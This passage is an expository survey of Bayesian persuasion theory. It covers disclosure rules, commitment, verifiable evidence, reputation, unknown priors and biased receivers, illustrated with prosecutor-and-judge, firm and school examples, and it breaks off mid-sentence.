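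If instead half of all customers had a match of 1 and half a match of 0, the firm could reach 71%. The average match would still be 0.5, but the firm could now separate out people whose match is exactly 0. So what the expert can achieve depends on the whole prior distribution, not just its average. We can still use the closure over estimates to test whether the expert can gain, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that persuasion helps exactly when the closure lies above the payoff at the prior average.

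Kolotilin (2018), in *Optimal information disclosure: A linear programming approach*, shows that an expert can produce a distribution of estimates if and only if the prior is a *mean-preserving spread* of it, meaning that adding zero-mean noise to the estimates gives back the prior distribution of states. *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* (2026) starts from the same condition and gives a product-recommendation example in which the best rule sorts the states into uncountably many groups.

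Kamenica explains how to represent each rule by a curve. For a given rule, let F(t) be the probability that the estimate is at most t, and let C(x) be the area under the graph of F from 0 to x. With a uniform state, full disclosure gives C(x) = x²/2, and no disclosure gives a curve that is 0 up to 0.5 and x − 0.5 afterwards. The curves that rules can produce are exactly the convex curves between these two. The probability that the estimate is at least 0.7 is 1 minus the slope of C just before 0.7.

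The firm therefore wants the curve to be as flat as possible just before 0.7. The curve's height at 0.7 must be at least 0.2, the height of the no-disclosure curve there. The flattest line that reaches this point without rising above x²/2 touches x²/2 at x = 0.4, where its slope is 0.4. This gives the firm 1 − 0.4 = 60%, with a cutoff of 0.4.

Kolotilin proves that, when the state has a continuous distribution, full disclosure is best if and only if the payoff is convex in the estimate. No disclosure is best if and only if the tangent to the payoff at the prior average never passes below the payoff. For an S-shaped payoff, convex at low estimates and concave at high ones, he shows that if neither extreme is best, the expert should reveal states below a cutoff exactly and send the same message for all states above it.

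An S-shaped payoff arises when the firm doesn't know how good a match the customer requires. Suppose the required level lies between 0 and 1 and is most likely to be near 0.5, with its density falling linearly to zero at each end. The firm then sells to 50% of customers whether it reveals everything or nothing. The best trial reveals every match below about 0.23 and pools the rest, which average 0.61. It sells to 55% of customers. Adding a customer with a match of 0.23 to the pool would raise that customer's chance of buying from 10% to 70% but lower the estimates of everyone else in the pool, and these two effects balance at the cutoff.

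Sometimes the expert can reach the concave closure over estimates even when the state is continuous. Suppose the state is uniform between 0 and 1 and the expert's payoff peaks at estimates of 0.4 and 0.6. A rule that sends "high" for 70% of the states above 0.5 and 30% of those below, and "low" otherwise, produces these two estimates. No single cutoff can, because the estimates below and above a cutoff always differ by 0.5. *On Monotone Persuasion* (2024) gives conditions under which a best rule produces two estimates and reaches the closure, and proves that an expert who can only pool neighbouring states then does strictly worse. This matters for grades and credit scores, which usually pool neighbouring states.

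### Why closer goals can mean less disclosure

Kamenica and Gentzkow find that bringing the expert's goals closer to the decision-maker's can lead the expert to reveal either more information or less. The expert has more reason to inform a decision-maker who will use the information as the expert would wish, but also needs less evidence to persuade her.

The judge's standard of proof illustrates the second effect. The prosecutor always wants a conviction, so a judge who convicts on weaker evidence has preferences closer to his. If she convicts only when her posterior probability of guilt is at least t, and t is above the prior of 0.3, his best rule leaves her with a posterior of either 0 or t, and he wins a fraction 0.3/t of the cases.

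| Posterior the judge requires | Posteriors under the best rule | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 only | 100 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 0 or 0.4 | 75 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 0 or 0.5 | 60 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 0 or 0.9 | 33 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 30 | 0 |

The prosecutor reveals nothing to the judge with the lowest standard and everything to the judge who requires certainty. Each rule in the table is strictly more informative than the one above it. For example, the next rule results from splitting the 0.4 group with further evidence, so that the judge's belief falls to 0 in a fifth of those cases and rises to 0.5 in the rest. The prosecutor does at least as well with a judge whose preferences are closer to his own.

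Suppose instead that the prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction, as before, plus a bonus of ρ whenever the verdict is right. If ρ is below 1, he still prefers to convict an innocent person, and his best rule is still the one that convicts 60%. A prosecutor who cares about justice, but less than about winning, therefore chooses the same rule as one who doesn't care about justice at all. If ρ is above 1, he prefers to acquit the innocent, and full disclosure is best. A later section considers whether an AI's designers could choose its reward to make its value function convex.

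Curello and Sinander (2022), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, ask when such a change leads to more disclosure in general. They study experts whose payoff depends on an average estimate, as is the case in every problem with two states. Adding a positive multiple of the decision-maker's payoff to the expert's makes the value function "coarsely more convex". This means that if splitting the decision-maker's estimate between two values never hurt the expert before, whatever her starting estimate between them, it still never does. With two states, this ensures that the expert reveals at least as much as before.

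With more than two states, an expert whose value function becomes more convex does not always reveal more. Suppose an expert pools the low states together and the high states together, and a change in its payoff makes the value function convex at low estimates. The expert may now reveal the lowest states exactly but move some middle states into the upper pool. The decision-maker learns more about the lowest states but can no longer tell those middle states from high ones. Curello and Sinander find a condition on the shape of the original payoff that rules this out for every continuous prior without gaps. S-shaped payoffs satisfy the condition, but they call it demanding and conclude that the effect of a change in goals often depends on the prior.

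How the expert cares about the decision-maker also matters. Curello and Sinander consider an expert who adds to its own payoff a concave function of the decision-maker's expected payoff, so it values improvements more when she is badly off. If the decision-maker from the earlier example, whose action equals her belief, has utility 2aω − a², she makes the same choices as before and her expected payoff at belief μ is μ². At a prior of 0.3, her expected payoff is 0.09 with no disclosure. Full disclosure gives her 0 in 70% of cases and 1 in the other 30%, an average of 0.30.

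An expert whose own payoff is a has no preference between disclosure rules. If it also values the fourth root of her expected payoff, its value function becomes μ + √μ, which is concave, so it reveals nothing. Disclosure would more than triple her average payoff, but the expert withholds the information to spare her the cases in which her expected payoff would be zero.

### When the decision-maker gains

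A decision-maker who updates correctly never loses on average from seeing a message, since she could ignore it and take her default action. But the expert's best rule often leaves her no better off. Suppose she has two actions and the expert always wants the one that is not her default. Under the expert's best rule, she either takes her default action or is indifferent between the two, so the information is worth nothing to her. This was true of the judge at every standard of proof above the prior, and it is also true of the firm's customer. If the customer's payoff is the match when she buys and 0.7 when she doesn't, a trial that revealed everything would be worth 0.045 to her on average, while the firm's best trial is worth 0.

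She can do better if she can adjust her action finely. In the first table, the expert with the threshold at 0.5 leads her to a belief of either 0 or 0.5. Her expected squared error falls from 0.21 to 0.15, because she makes no mistake in the 40% of cases where she learns the state is 0. The expert with payoff a² reduces her error to zero.

Private information can also help the receiver, because an expert who doesn't know what she knows may give her stronger evidence than she needs. Kolotilin's example is a school that grades students for an employer. One student in five is strong, and the employer hires anyone whose chance of being strong is at least one half. The employer also interviews each student, and the interview correctly identifies whether the student is strong with probability p.

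With p = 0.7, the school does best by giving a top grade so convincing that the employer hires even after a bad interview. About 29 of every 100 students get this grade, including all 20 strong ones. If the employer gains 1 from each strong hire and loses 1 from each weak one, it gains about 11 per 100 students. With p = 0.72, the school does better with a weaker grade that persuades the employer only after a good interview. About 71 of every 100 students get that grade, and about 29 of them interview well and are hired. Half of those hired are weak, so the employer gains nothing. The slightly better interview leaves the employer worse off because the school responds by revealing less.

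Limiting what the decision-maker can do may help her too. Su, Kempe and Subramanian (2021), in *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals*, study a decision-maker who can take the expert's preferred action only with limited probability. They assume that, whichever action she takes, the expert prefers it to match the state. For example, suppose a judge may convict at most 40 of 100 defendants, 30 of whom are guilty, and the prosecutor likes all convictions but slightly prefers convicting the guilty. He wants all 30 guilty defendants to be among the 40 convicted, so he puts only 10 innocent ones in the "guilty" group. The judge is then right 90 times in 100, compared with 70 when she was free to convict everyone. Su and colleagues prove that with two states, under mild conditions, a tighter limit never harms the decision-maker, but they show by example that it can with three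 or more.

Limits on the expert can also lead him to reveal everything. If the law let the prosecutor choose only between a perfect test and no test, he would choose the perfect test because it would get him 30 convictions instead of none. The judge would then be right every time.

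## Theory: what changes when the expert cannot commit

The prosecutor's best rule sometimes requires him to clear a defendant he would rather see convicted, and we have so far assumed that he follows it.

### The prosecutor without a binding rule

Suppose the prosecutor knows the truth about each defendant and may say anything he likes, which is the case of cheap talk. If some statement led the judge to convict, he would make it about every defendant. It would then carry no information, her belief in guilt would stay at 0.3, and she would acquit. Kamenica and Lin (2025), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, point out that only one equilibrium outcome is possible: the judge ignores the prosecutor and acquits everyone. (An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither party can gain by changing course alone.)

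Under verifiable disclosure, the prosecutor can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Suppose he has complete proof of guilt or innocence in every case. If silence led to a conviction, he would stay silent about all 70 innocent defendants in every 100. He could also stay silent about at most 30 guilty ones, so the judge's belief in guilt after silence would be at most 0.3, and she would acquit. Silence must therefore lead to acquittal, so he shows the proof whenever the defendant is guilty. The judge can then treat silence as a sign of innocence, and she convicts 30% of the time.

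| What the prosecutor can do | Judge convicts | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Say anything | 0% | 70% |
| Withhold complete proof, but not forge it | 30% | 100% |
| Commit to a disclosure rule | 60% | 70% |

A prosecutor who can commit gains 60 convictions per 100 cases if he could otherwise only make claims without proof, and 30 if he has complete proof. The judge does best when the prosecutor has complete proof but cannot commit.

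A weaker form of commitment is enough to reach 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider an expert who chooses an investigation in public, sees the result in private and may conceal it, but cannot forge it. They prove that the possible outcomes are the same as under full commitment. If the prosecutor orders the investigation that implicates 3/7 of the innocent, he will show every "guilty" result, and the judge will assume that a missing result was "innocent". He wins twice as often as the prosecutor with complete proof because he never learns which of the 60 implicated defendants are guilty. If he could prove the guilt of the 30 who are, the judge would expect him to do so and acquit the rest.

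### Kamenica and Gentzkow's defence, and an upper bound

Legal duties, published grading policies, registered trials and reputation can all bind an expert, and the first section gave these as the main examples. Kamenica and Gentzkow also mention rating agencies that publish how they score hospitals, and firms whose contracts specify what a performance review will examine. Tobacco companies commission outside studies of smoking and may find it difficult to suppress or distort the results.

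These arrangements differ in strength. Anyone can compare a finished trial with its registered design. Reputation works only if the expert gains more from future trust than from lying today, and even then it may not be enough, as the theory of repeated dealings described below shows. A later section discusses whether anything comparable could bind an AI system.

Their other argument applies even when the expert cannot commit. However the parties communicate, a decision-maker who updates correctly ends up with a Bayes-plausible set of posteriors, and a committed expert could produce the same set with a disclosure rule. The expert therefore does at least as well under the best committed rule as under any other form of communication, including cheap talk and verifiable disclosure. The prosecutor can win convictions in at most 60% of cases by giving information.

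### When commitment is worth nothing

An expert without commitment can sometimes reach this ceiling. The prosecutor who gets a bonus of more than 1 for a correct verdict prefers to see the innocent acquitted. His best rule is full disclosure, and he has no reason to break it, so the judge can believe him even if nothing binds him.

Kamenica and Lin generalize this example. They call a rule *partitional* if it assigns each state a single message, without randomizing. They prove that, with finitely many states and actions and leaving aside exceptional utility functions, the expert gains nothing from commitment exactly when some partitional rule is optimal. An expert who gains from commitment must therefore also gain from randomizing.

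One half of the proof starts from a best rule that is partitional. Suppose that in some state the expert would prefer an action that the rule recommends in a different state. The expert could then recommend that action in this state with a small probability. The decision-maker would still obey, because she clearly preferred each recommended action and a small change does not reverse that. This would make the expert better off, so the original rule could not have been the best. Under a best partitional rule, the expert therefore never wants to swap one recommendation for another, and will follow the rule without being bound to it.

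Suppose the prosecutor's rule is to randomly send "guilty" for some innocent defendants and "innocent" for others. Following it requires him to accept either outcome. He always prefers a conviction, so without commitment he would send "guilty" for all of them.

Kamenica and Lin apply the theorem to schools. They call a grading policy fair if students who are alike in everything that matters to the school or the employer get the same grade. A school that gains by committing to a policy must prefer an unfair one. The policy in the earlier example is unfair because it gives the top grade to 3/7 of the weaker students but not to the other 4/7, who are no weaker. Under the theorem, commitment can still be valuable when randomizing is banned. A prosecutor limited to partitional rules would win 30% of cases with commitment and none under cheap talk.

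Commitment adds nothing in about one quarter of cases when there are two actions and many states, and each party's utilities are random numbers between 0 and 1. The expert would like to recommend its own favourite action in every state, and it needs no commitment to do so if the decision-maker is willing to follow both recommendations. Her preferences are unrelated to the expert's, so there is an even chance that the first action is better for her, on average, in the states where the expert recommends it, and an even chance that the same is true of the second. With three actions, each recommendation has a one-in-three chance of being best for her, and the share falls to 1/27. With few states the share may be higher, but it is never lower. These figures describe randomly drawn utility functions, so they are a poor guide to how often real advisers need commitment, but they do show that commitment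 is worthless in more than a few exceptional cases.

### When evidence can replace commitment

The prosecutor with complete proof fell short of a 60% conviction rate because there were only two states, guilty and innocent. In *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, Titova (2022) gives defendants degrees of guilt, spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The judge wants to convict defendants who are at least 70% guilty, who are still 30 in 100, and she convicts whenever the chance that a defendant is one of them is at least one half.

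The prosecutor can now prove the statement "at least 40% guilty" for 60 defendants in every 100. Half of them are above 70%, so the judge convicts them all. The prosecutor gains nothing by proving more about the guiltiest, since the judge already convicts them, and he cannot prove the statement about anyone below 40%. He therefore reaches a 60% conviction rate with evidence alone. The cutoff replaces the coin toss because it separates the 30 innocent defendants he wants to convict from the 40 he gives up.

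This conflicts with a well-known result. Grossman and Milgrom showed in 1981 that a seller who can prove the quality of a product will reveal it exactly. The owner of the best product proves its quality to avoid being taken for average, then the owner of the next best does the same, and so on down. The argument requires the buyer to respond to every small improvement, for instance by buying a little more. A judge who can only convict or acquit can't do this, so a prosecutor with a very guilty defendant doesn't mind leaving him in a group with less guilty ones.

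Titova and Zhang (2025), in a paper also called *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, study an expert who cares only about the decision-maker's action. They show that evidence can replace commitment if and only if some best rule leaves no action to chance and gives the expert, in every state, at least the payoff from proving that state. With two actions and a continuous range of states, such a rule always exists.

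With three actions, the expert may do worse without commitment. Suppose the judge gives a long sentence if she is certain that a defendant is at least 70% guilty, a short sentence if she thinks there is at least a one-half chance of this but isn't certain, and an acquittal otherwise. The prosecutor values a long sentence at 1 and a short one at 0.9. If he could commit, he would reveal only whether guilt is above 40%. He would then win short sentences in 60 of every 100 cases, for an average payoff of 0.54. Without commitment, he would prove the guilt of the 30 guiltiest defendants to win long sentences. The judge would then acquit everyone else, and his average payoff would be 0.30.

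In these models the expert already has the evidence. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, Arieli and Stewart (2026) let the expert gather it in secret. A drug company, for example, may run several trials and submit only the favourable ones, but it cannot falsify a result. The regulator doesn't know how many trials the company ran or how it designed the ones it left out.

Such an expert can still be credible, because the decision-maker can allow for the hidden results. Suppose that the prosecutor can always run one test, and that after each test there is an even chance that he can run another. He repeats the same test as often as he can and shows the judge one positive result if he has any. A guilty defendant always tests positive, and an innocent one does so with probability 3/11. Over all the tests, an innocent defendant then has a 3/7 chance of at least one positive, the same as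 under the committed rule. If the judge knew that he had run only one test, a positive result would raise her belief in guilt to about 0.61. Because he may have run others, her belief rises only to 0.5, which is still enough for her to convict. The prosecutor wins 60% of cases, but with a more accurate test than he would have needed with commitment.

Arieli and Stewart prove that an expert can match the commitment payoff in this way under two conditions. First, the expert must always be able to run at least one experiment. Second, the decision-maker must have some response to unexpected evidence that the expert likes no better than the actions its best rule would produce. The second condition always holds if the expert cares only about the decision-maker's action. The first matters for the prosecutor, because if he sometimes could not run any test, some guilty defendants would go free and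 he would win less than 60% of the time.

The decision-maker must also know how likely each number of experiments is and be ready to dismiss unexpected kinds of evidence. Under the main theorem, she may dismiss even conclusive proof. Arieli and Stewart show that the result still holds when she doesn't do this, provided she has a suitable response to each piece of evidence. But they also cite a related model by Dai, Fudenberg and Pei in which the expert sometimes cannot reach the commitment payoff under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

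### When the expert can sometimes change the message

Real institutions often fall between full commitment and none. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies an expert who announces a rule and leaves an institution to carry it out. With probability χ the institution follows the rule. Otherwise the expert learns the state and picks the message. The decision-maker knows χ but cannot tell whether the institution followed the rule.

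Suppose a laboratory carries out the prosecutor's investigation. Whenever he can interfere, he makes it report "guilty". If the official rule implicates an innocent defendant with probability q, the total chance that an innocent defendant produces "guilty" is

χq + (1 − χ).

The judge convicts only if the overall chance that an innocent defendant is reported guilty is at most 3/7. The prosecutor therefore sets q, the rate at which the official rule reports innocent defendants as guilty, to (χ − 4/7)/χ, where χ is the probability that the laboratory follows the rule. If the laboratory is sure to follow it, q is 3/7. If it does so 80% of the time, the prosecutor lowers q to 2/7 to make up for his own interference, and still wins 60% of cases. At χ = 4/7 the official rule must reveal everything. Below that level, even a perfect official test leaves too many innocent people in the "guilty" group,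 so the judge convicts nobody and the prosecutor's success rate drops abruptly from 60% to zero.

Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever commitment has any value, a sudden drop of this kind occurs at some prior and some level of credibility. It rarely occurs at χ = 1, so an expert with nearly perfect commitment usually gets nearly the full payoff. A later section describes a laboratory game that varies the probability χ.

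Weaker commitment can also benefit the decision-maker. In the paper's main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment of 2 earns the firm 1 if the economy is good and loses 1 if it is bad. A small investment of 1 earns 3/4 or loses 1/4. The firm makes the large investment if it puts the chance of a good economy at 3/4 or more, no investment if it puts the chance below 1/4, and the small investment otherwise.

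If the bank always resists political pressure, the leader's best report leads the firm to believe that the probability of a good state is either 1/4 or 3/4, equally often. The firm invests 1.5 on average, and its expected profit is 1/4, the same as with no report. If the bank resists only two times in three, good news from that report no longer justifies a large investment. The leader now does best by asking for a report that reveals everything, because the firm will trust good news enough to invest heavily only if the bank reports bad news when it resists pressure. Good news is still sometimes faked, but it raises the firm's belief to 3/4, and bad news is always true. Average investment falls to 4/3, while the firm's expected profit rises to 1/3.

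*Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2024) describes an exception to the rule that slight doubts about commitment do little harm. Suppose the judge thinks a life sentence and the death penalty equally just, while the prosecutor would rather see an acquittal than an execution. The judge is indifferent between the two sentences whatever she believes, so the prosecutor cannot sway her with slightly stronger evidence, as he can when she is indifferent between conviction and acquittal. If she always chose death over life imprisonment, he would do best to reveal nothing. This problem does not arise when each action that is ever best for the decision-maker is the only best one at some belief.

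### When the public sees only the totals

An outsider may be unable to check how a school grades each student, but can often see how many students get each grade. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) call a rule credible if the expert cannot gain by secretly reassigning messages while keeping each message's overall frequency the same.

Lin and Liu compare two experts whose problems use the same numbers as the prosecutor's. One is a dealer with 100 used cars, of which 30 are good. A buyer wants a car only if it has at least a one-half chance of being good. The dealer gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and 0 from keeping a bad one. With commitment, the dealer would pass the 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones. Without commitment, it could secretly fail the good cars and pass 30 more bad ones instead. The public would still see 60 passes and 40 fails, and the dealer would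 sell as many cars while keeping the good ones. Buyers foresee this and ignore the ratings. Lin and Liu prove that no rule that is credible in their sense sells any cars.

A school with 30 strong students in every 100 gets 2 for placing a strong student and 1 for placing a weak one. Any such swap would give a strong student's job to a weak one, which the school doesn't want. Its best rule is therefore credible, and it loses nothing by lacking full commitment. The dealer's case is different because the school, like the employer, gains more from a placement when the student is strong, whereas the dealer gains less from a sale when the car is good.

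The prosecutor falls between the two. He values all convictions equally, so he gains nothing from a swap, and every rule is credible. In principle, he would need to publish only how often his investigations implicate defendants. But this credibility is fragile because it depends on his indifference. If he slightly preferred convicting innocent people, he would be in the dealer's position and could persuade nobody.

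### Reputation

Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, ask whether concern for future credibility can replace commitment. Their expert is an online seller who meets a new customer each round, and each customer can see past messages and reviews. The same reasoning applies to a prosecutor who meets a new judge at each trial, if the truth comes out after every verdict.

Judges can punish the prosecutor for a false "guilty" by ignoring him for a time. If he would lose at least as much from being ignored as he gained from the false conviction, and he cares enough about the future, he will tell the truth. The judges then never have to punish him, and he wins 30% of cases.

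The 60% rule is harder to sustain. The prosecutor must call 3/7 of innocent defendants guilty and the rest innocent, and he will do both only if he is indifferent between them. The punishment for each false "guilty" must therefore cancel the whole gain from that conviction, so only convictions of guilty people add to his long-run average, which is again 30%. If the later evidence about guilt is right only 90% of the time, judges sometimes punish him for honest reports, and the average falls to about 27%. Best and Quigley prove that, outside exceptional cases, a patient expert can match the commitment payoff only if others learn the truth without error and the best rule doesn't require randomizing.

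They propose two remedies. In the first, the expert tosses a coin under a cup and looks at it before speaking, and the decision-maker lifts the cup after she has acted. The prosecutor could use a weighted coin that lands heads 3/7 of the time and call an innocent defendant guilty only on heads. Anyone can later check whether he followed the coin, so judges need to punish only real violations. If the defendant's actual guilt or innocence always becomes known, the prosecutor again wins 60% of cases.

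In the second remedy, a review site tests the seller's record after long stretches of sales and publishes only a "good" or "bad" rating. Customers don't know when the next test is due. Over a long stretch, the site can distinguish a seller who lies as often as the rule allows from one who lies more, so it rarely punishes a seller who follows the rule. The seller's payoff can get arbitrarily close to the commitment payoff. The published version, *Persuasion for the long run*, likewise concludes that coarse summaries can support persuasion without loss where a full public record often cannot.

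Best and Quigley see some support for this in a 2002 rule that made US brokerages publish the overall distribution of their recommendations. The proportion of "buy" recommendations fell from 60% to 42%, and stock prices began to respond more strongly to recommendations. Both changes fit the theory, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) studies a harder case, in which others see the expert's actions but never learn the information behind them. It finds that reputation can still support some persuasion rules if lying slightly lowers the expert's payoff.

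### When the decision-maker must work out the rule

An expert may commit to a rule that the decision-maker does not know. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025), in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*, study a decision-maker who learns the rule from experience. After each round she finds out the true state. She counts how often each state has occurred with each message, treats these frequencies as her posterior, and takes the action that looks best.

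The rules that are best in the standard model do badly here. The prosecutor's rule leaves the judge exactly at 0.5, where she is indifferent. After 25 "guilty" messages, she may have counted 13 guilty defendants or only 12, and if she counted 12, she acquits. She convicts about half the time she sees "guilty", so the prosecutor's success rate is about 30%, no better than under full disclosure. More experience hardly helps, because her estimate stays close to 0.5 and is as likely to fall below it as above.

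The prosecutor can do better by giving stronger evidence than a judge who knew his rule would need. If he implicates only 2/7 of innocent defendants, he says "guilty" in half of all cases, and 60% of those defendants are guilty. After 25 such messages, the judge's count has about an 85% chance of favouring conviction, so the prosecutor wins about 42% of cases. After 100 messages he wins about 49%, close to the 50% he would win if she knew the rule.

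Probine and colleagues prove a general upper bound on what the expert loses when the decision-maker has to learn the expert's rule. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds. It is larger when the rule uses many messages, when the messages leave much uncertainty about the state, and when the decision-maker's posteriors lie close to a point where she would switch actions. The expert therefore has reason to use fewer messages and reveal more.

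Learning can be slow if there are many states. The paper constructs a family of problems with n states in which the number of rounds needed to get within 1/n of the best payoff grows at least as fast as n⁴. Doubling the number of states multiplies that minimum by about 16.

The researchers also simulated a city planner who sends alerts about 20 possible incidents. The planner wants visitors to stay far from an incident, while the visitors want to be near the centre and only need to avoid the affected blocks. With alerts designed for visitors who had 100 rounds of experience, nearly all of the planner's payoff came from two messages, compared with four under the standard best rule. These alerts also made the visitors' best destination stand out more clearly from the second best.

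## Theory: unknown priors, biased decision-makers and the cost of computation

The prosecutor's best rule leaves the judge only just willing to convict, so a small mistake about her can make it fail. If her prior is 0.25 instead of the 0.3 he assumed, the message "guilty" raises her belief only to about 0.44, and she never convicts.

Underestimating the judge's prior hurts the prosecutor much less than overestimating it. If her prior is 0.35, the same message raises her belief in guilt to about 0.56, and she convicts every time she sees it. He loses only the convictions he could have added by implicating 54% of innocent defendants instead of 43%. A prosecutor who is unsure of the judge's prior therefore has reason to give her stronger evidence than he thinks she needs.

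### When the two sides openly disagree

Sometimes the two sides have different priors and each knows the other's. Suppose the prosecutor thinks that 30% of defendants are guilty and knows that the judge thinks 25% are. He can implicate all of the guilty and 1/3 of the innocent. The judge then believes an implicated defendant is guilty with probability exactly 0.5, which is just enough for her to convict, and the prosecutor expects to win 53% of cases.

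Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, solve the general problem. Both parties apply Bayes' rule to the same message, so the expert can work out the decision-maker's posterior from its own. Let r(ω) be her prior probability of state ω divided by the expert's. If the expert's posterior is μ, hers is

μ(ω) r(ω) / Σ μ(ω′) r(ω′),

where the sum runs over all states. In the example, the message "guilty" takes the prosecutor to 0.5625 and the judge to 0.5. The formula is the same for every disclosure rule, so the expert can plot its payoff against its own posterior and draw the concave closure as before. Both parties must give every state a positive probability.

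Disagreement can also make otherwise pointless persuasion worthwhile. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project, and the bureaucrat's effort equals his estimate of its benefit. The benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician gives these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while the more optimistic bureaucrat gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50.

Without any information, his effort is 1.7. The politician expects that a pilot study revealing the benefit would lower his effort to 1.1 on average. She does better with a study that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5, and if it isn't, his effort rises to about 1.83. She thinks the second result has a 90% chance, so she expects an average effort of 1.8.

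If the politician and the bureaucrat shared a prior, she would gain nothing, because her payoff is linear in his estimate. Alonso and Câmara prove that with three or more states, an expert in this kind of problem gains from some study for almost every pair of priors. This holds even when the expert's and decision-maker's utility functions are exact opposites, although an expert who shared the decision-maker's prior would then reveal nothing. But the politician's expected gain depends on her own prior. Under the bureaucrat's prior, the favourable result has a 60% chance, and his average effort stays at 1.7.

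### Rules that guard against the worst case

A prosecutor may have to plan his investigation before he knows which judge will hear the case. In *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, Kosterina (2022) studies an expert who knows only a range of possible priors and wants the best guaranteed result. Suppose the prosecutor still thinks 30% of defendants are guilty, but the judge's prior could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. He must satisfy the most sceptical judge, so he implicates only 1/4 of the innocent. He then expects to win 47.5% of cases whichever judge he gets. The standard rule would win 60% of cases with some judges and none with the others.

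The problem is harder when guilt comes in degrees, because the worst prior then depends on the prosecutor's rule. Suppose the judge convicts if her estimate of a defendant's guilt is at least 70%, and the rule implicates everyone above 40%. A judge who believes most defendants are just above 40% will find the message unconvincing. If the prosecutor raises the cutoff to 50%, the worst prior becomes one that puts most defendants just above 50%.

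Kosterina shows that the prosecutor should hedge by implicating more kinds of defendants, but each with a lower probability. A defendant weakens the message more the further he falls short of 70% and the more often the rule implicates him. The best rule keeps the product of this shortfall and the probability of being implicated equal across the defendants whom it sometimes implicates and sometimes clears. A defendant at 30% falls short by twice as much as one at 50%, so the rule implicates him half as often. The rule may therefore implicate even the completely innocent. A prosecutor who knew the judge's prior and shared it would always clear them.

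The judge still prefers a prosecutor who is ignorant of her prior to one who knows it exactly. In the two-state example, a judge whose prior is 0.3 is right 82.5% of the time, compared with 70% under the standard rule. Kosterina suggests that courts might therefore limit what prosecutors learn about the judge. But she finds that making an ignorant prosecutor more ignorant can hurt both sides.

A prosecutor who knows the judge's prior may still not know what else the judge will hear. *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best* (Dworczak and Pavan, 2022) considers a defendant who is innocent with probability 1/2, and guilty of a misdemeanour or a felony with probability 1/4 each. The judge convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 2/3. She gives a convicted defendant the maximum sentence if she thinks a felony is at least as likely as a misdemeanour, and a shorter one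 otherwise. The table shows the average sentence, counting acquittals as zero, if sentences range from 2 to 10 years.

| Disclosure rule | No other evidence | Worst possible witness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard best rule: clear half of the innocent, pool everyone else | 7.5 years | almost 0 |
| Reveal everything | 3 years | 3 years |
| Clear all the innocent, pool the two guilty groups | 5 years | 3 years |

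The standard rule leaves the judge's belief in a defendant's guilt at exactly 2/3. A hostile witness who knows the truth can then identify a few of the felons. The judge convicts them, but her belief in the guilt of the others in the group drops just below 2/3, so she acquits them all. If the prosecutor clears every innocent defendant, no witness can make her doubt the guilt of the rest. At worst, a witness reveals who committed which crime, which leaves the prosecutor no worse off than if he had revealed everything himself.

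Dworczak and Pavan recommend that the expert keep only the rules that give the best guarantee, then choose the one that does best in the situation it considers most likely. The guarantee assumes a hostile witness who knows everything, which is extreme. Dworczak and Pavan note that Hu and Weng studied an expert with only slight doubts about the decision-maker's other information and found that the standard rules are robust.

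Other researchers try to make worst-case design less pessimistic. The prosecutor in *Data-Driven Persuasion* has seen how often similar judges convicted in the past, and he guards only against priors that could explain those verdicts. *Persuasion without Priors* (2022) evaluates a rule by its *regret*, which is how much more the expert could have got if it had known the prior and the utility functions. The expert chooses the rule with the smallest worst-case regret.

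### Learning the prior from verdicts

An expert who faces the same problem many times can learn the prior. Li and Lin (2025), in *Information Design with Unknown Prior*, study an expert who meets a new decision-maker in each of T rounds. Each decision-maker knows the true distribution of states, but the expert does not. Li and Lin analyze how fast the expert's total regret grows with T.

The prosecutor could estimate the prior by counting how many defendants turn out to be guilty, but he would have to learn the truth about each one, and sampling error would make his total regret grow at least as fast as √T. Li and Lin's method uses the verdicts instead. If the prosecutor knows that the prior lies between 0.2 and 0.4, he can start with the rule that would leave a judge whose prior is 0.3 indifferent between convicting and acquitting. If the judge convicts when she sees "guilty", her prior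 is at least 0.3, and he tests 0.35 next. If she acquits, her prior is at most 0.3, and he tests 0.25. Each informative verdict halves the range.

Even a close estimate of the prior can fail, because the best rule for a prior of 0.301 never persuades if the true prior is 0.3. The expert therefore adjusts the final rule so that it persuades at every prior close to the estimate. Li and Lin prove that total regret then grows like log T, and that no method can do better in general. When the decision-maker has only two actions, a more careful search reduces the growth to log log T, which is also the best possible. For a million rounds, √T is 1,000, log T is about 14 and log log T is less than 3, although each bound includes a constant that depends on the problem.

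These results assume that each decision-maker appears only once, so she has no reason to mislead the expert. A judge who faced the same prosecutor every week might acquit defendants she would otherwise convict, to make him think she needed stronger evidence.

### Decision-makers who misjudge evidence

So far the judge has followed Bayes' rule, even when her prior was unexpected. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) allows for systematic mistakes. It assumes that the decision-maker's belief after a message depends only on the prior and the correct Bayesian posterior. The expert can then calculate its payoff at each correct posterior from the action the decision-maker takes at her distorted belief, and draw the concave closure of this payoff function. Alonso and Câmara's problem is a special case, because a decision-maker with a different prior from the expert's behaves like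 one who distorts the expert's posterior in a particular way.

Consider a judge who reacts too little to evidence and keeps 20% of the weight on her prior. If the correct posterior is ν, her belief is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8ν. Under the standard rule, the message "guilty" brings her to 0.46 instead of 0.5, so she always acquits. She convicts only if

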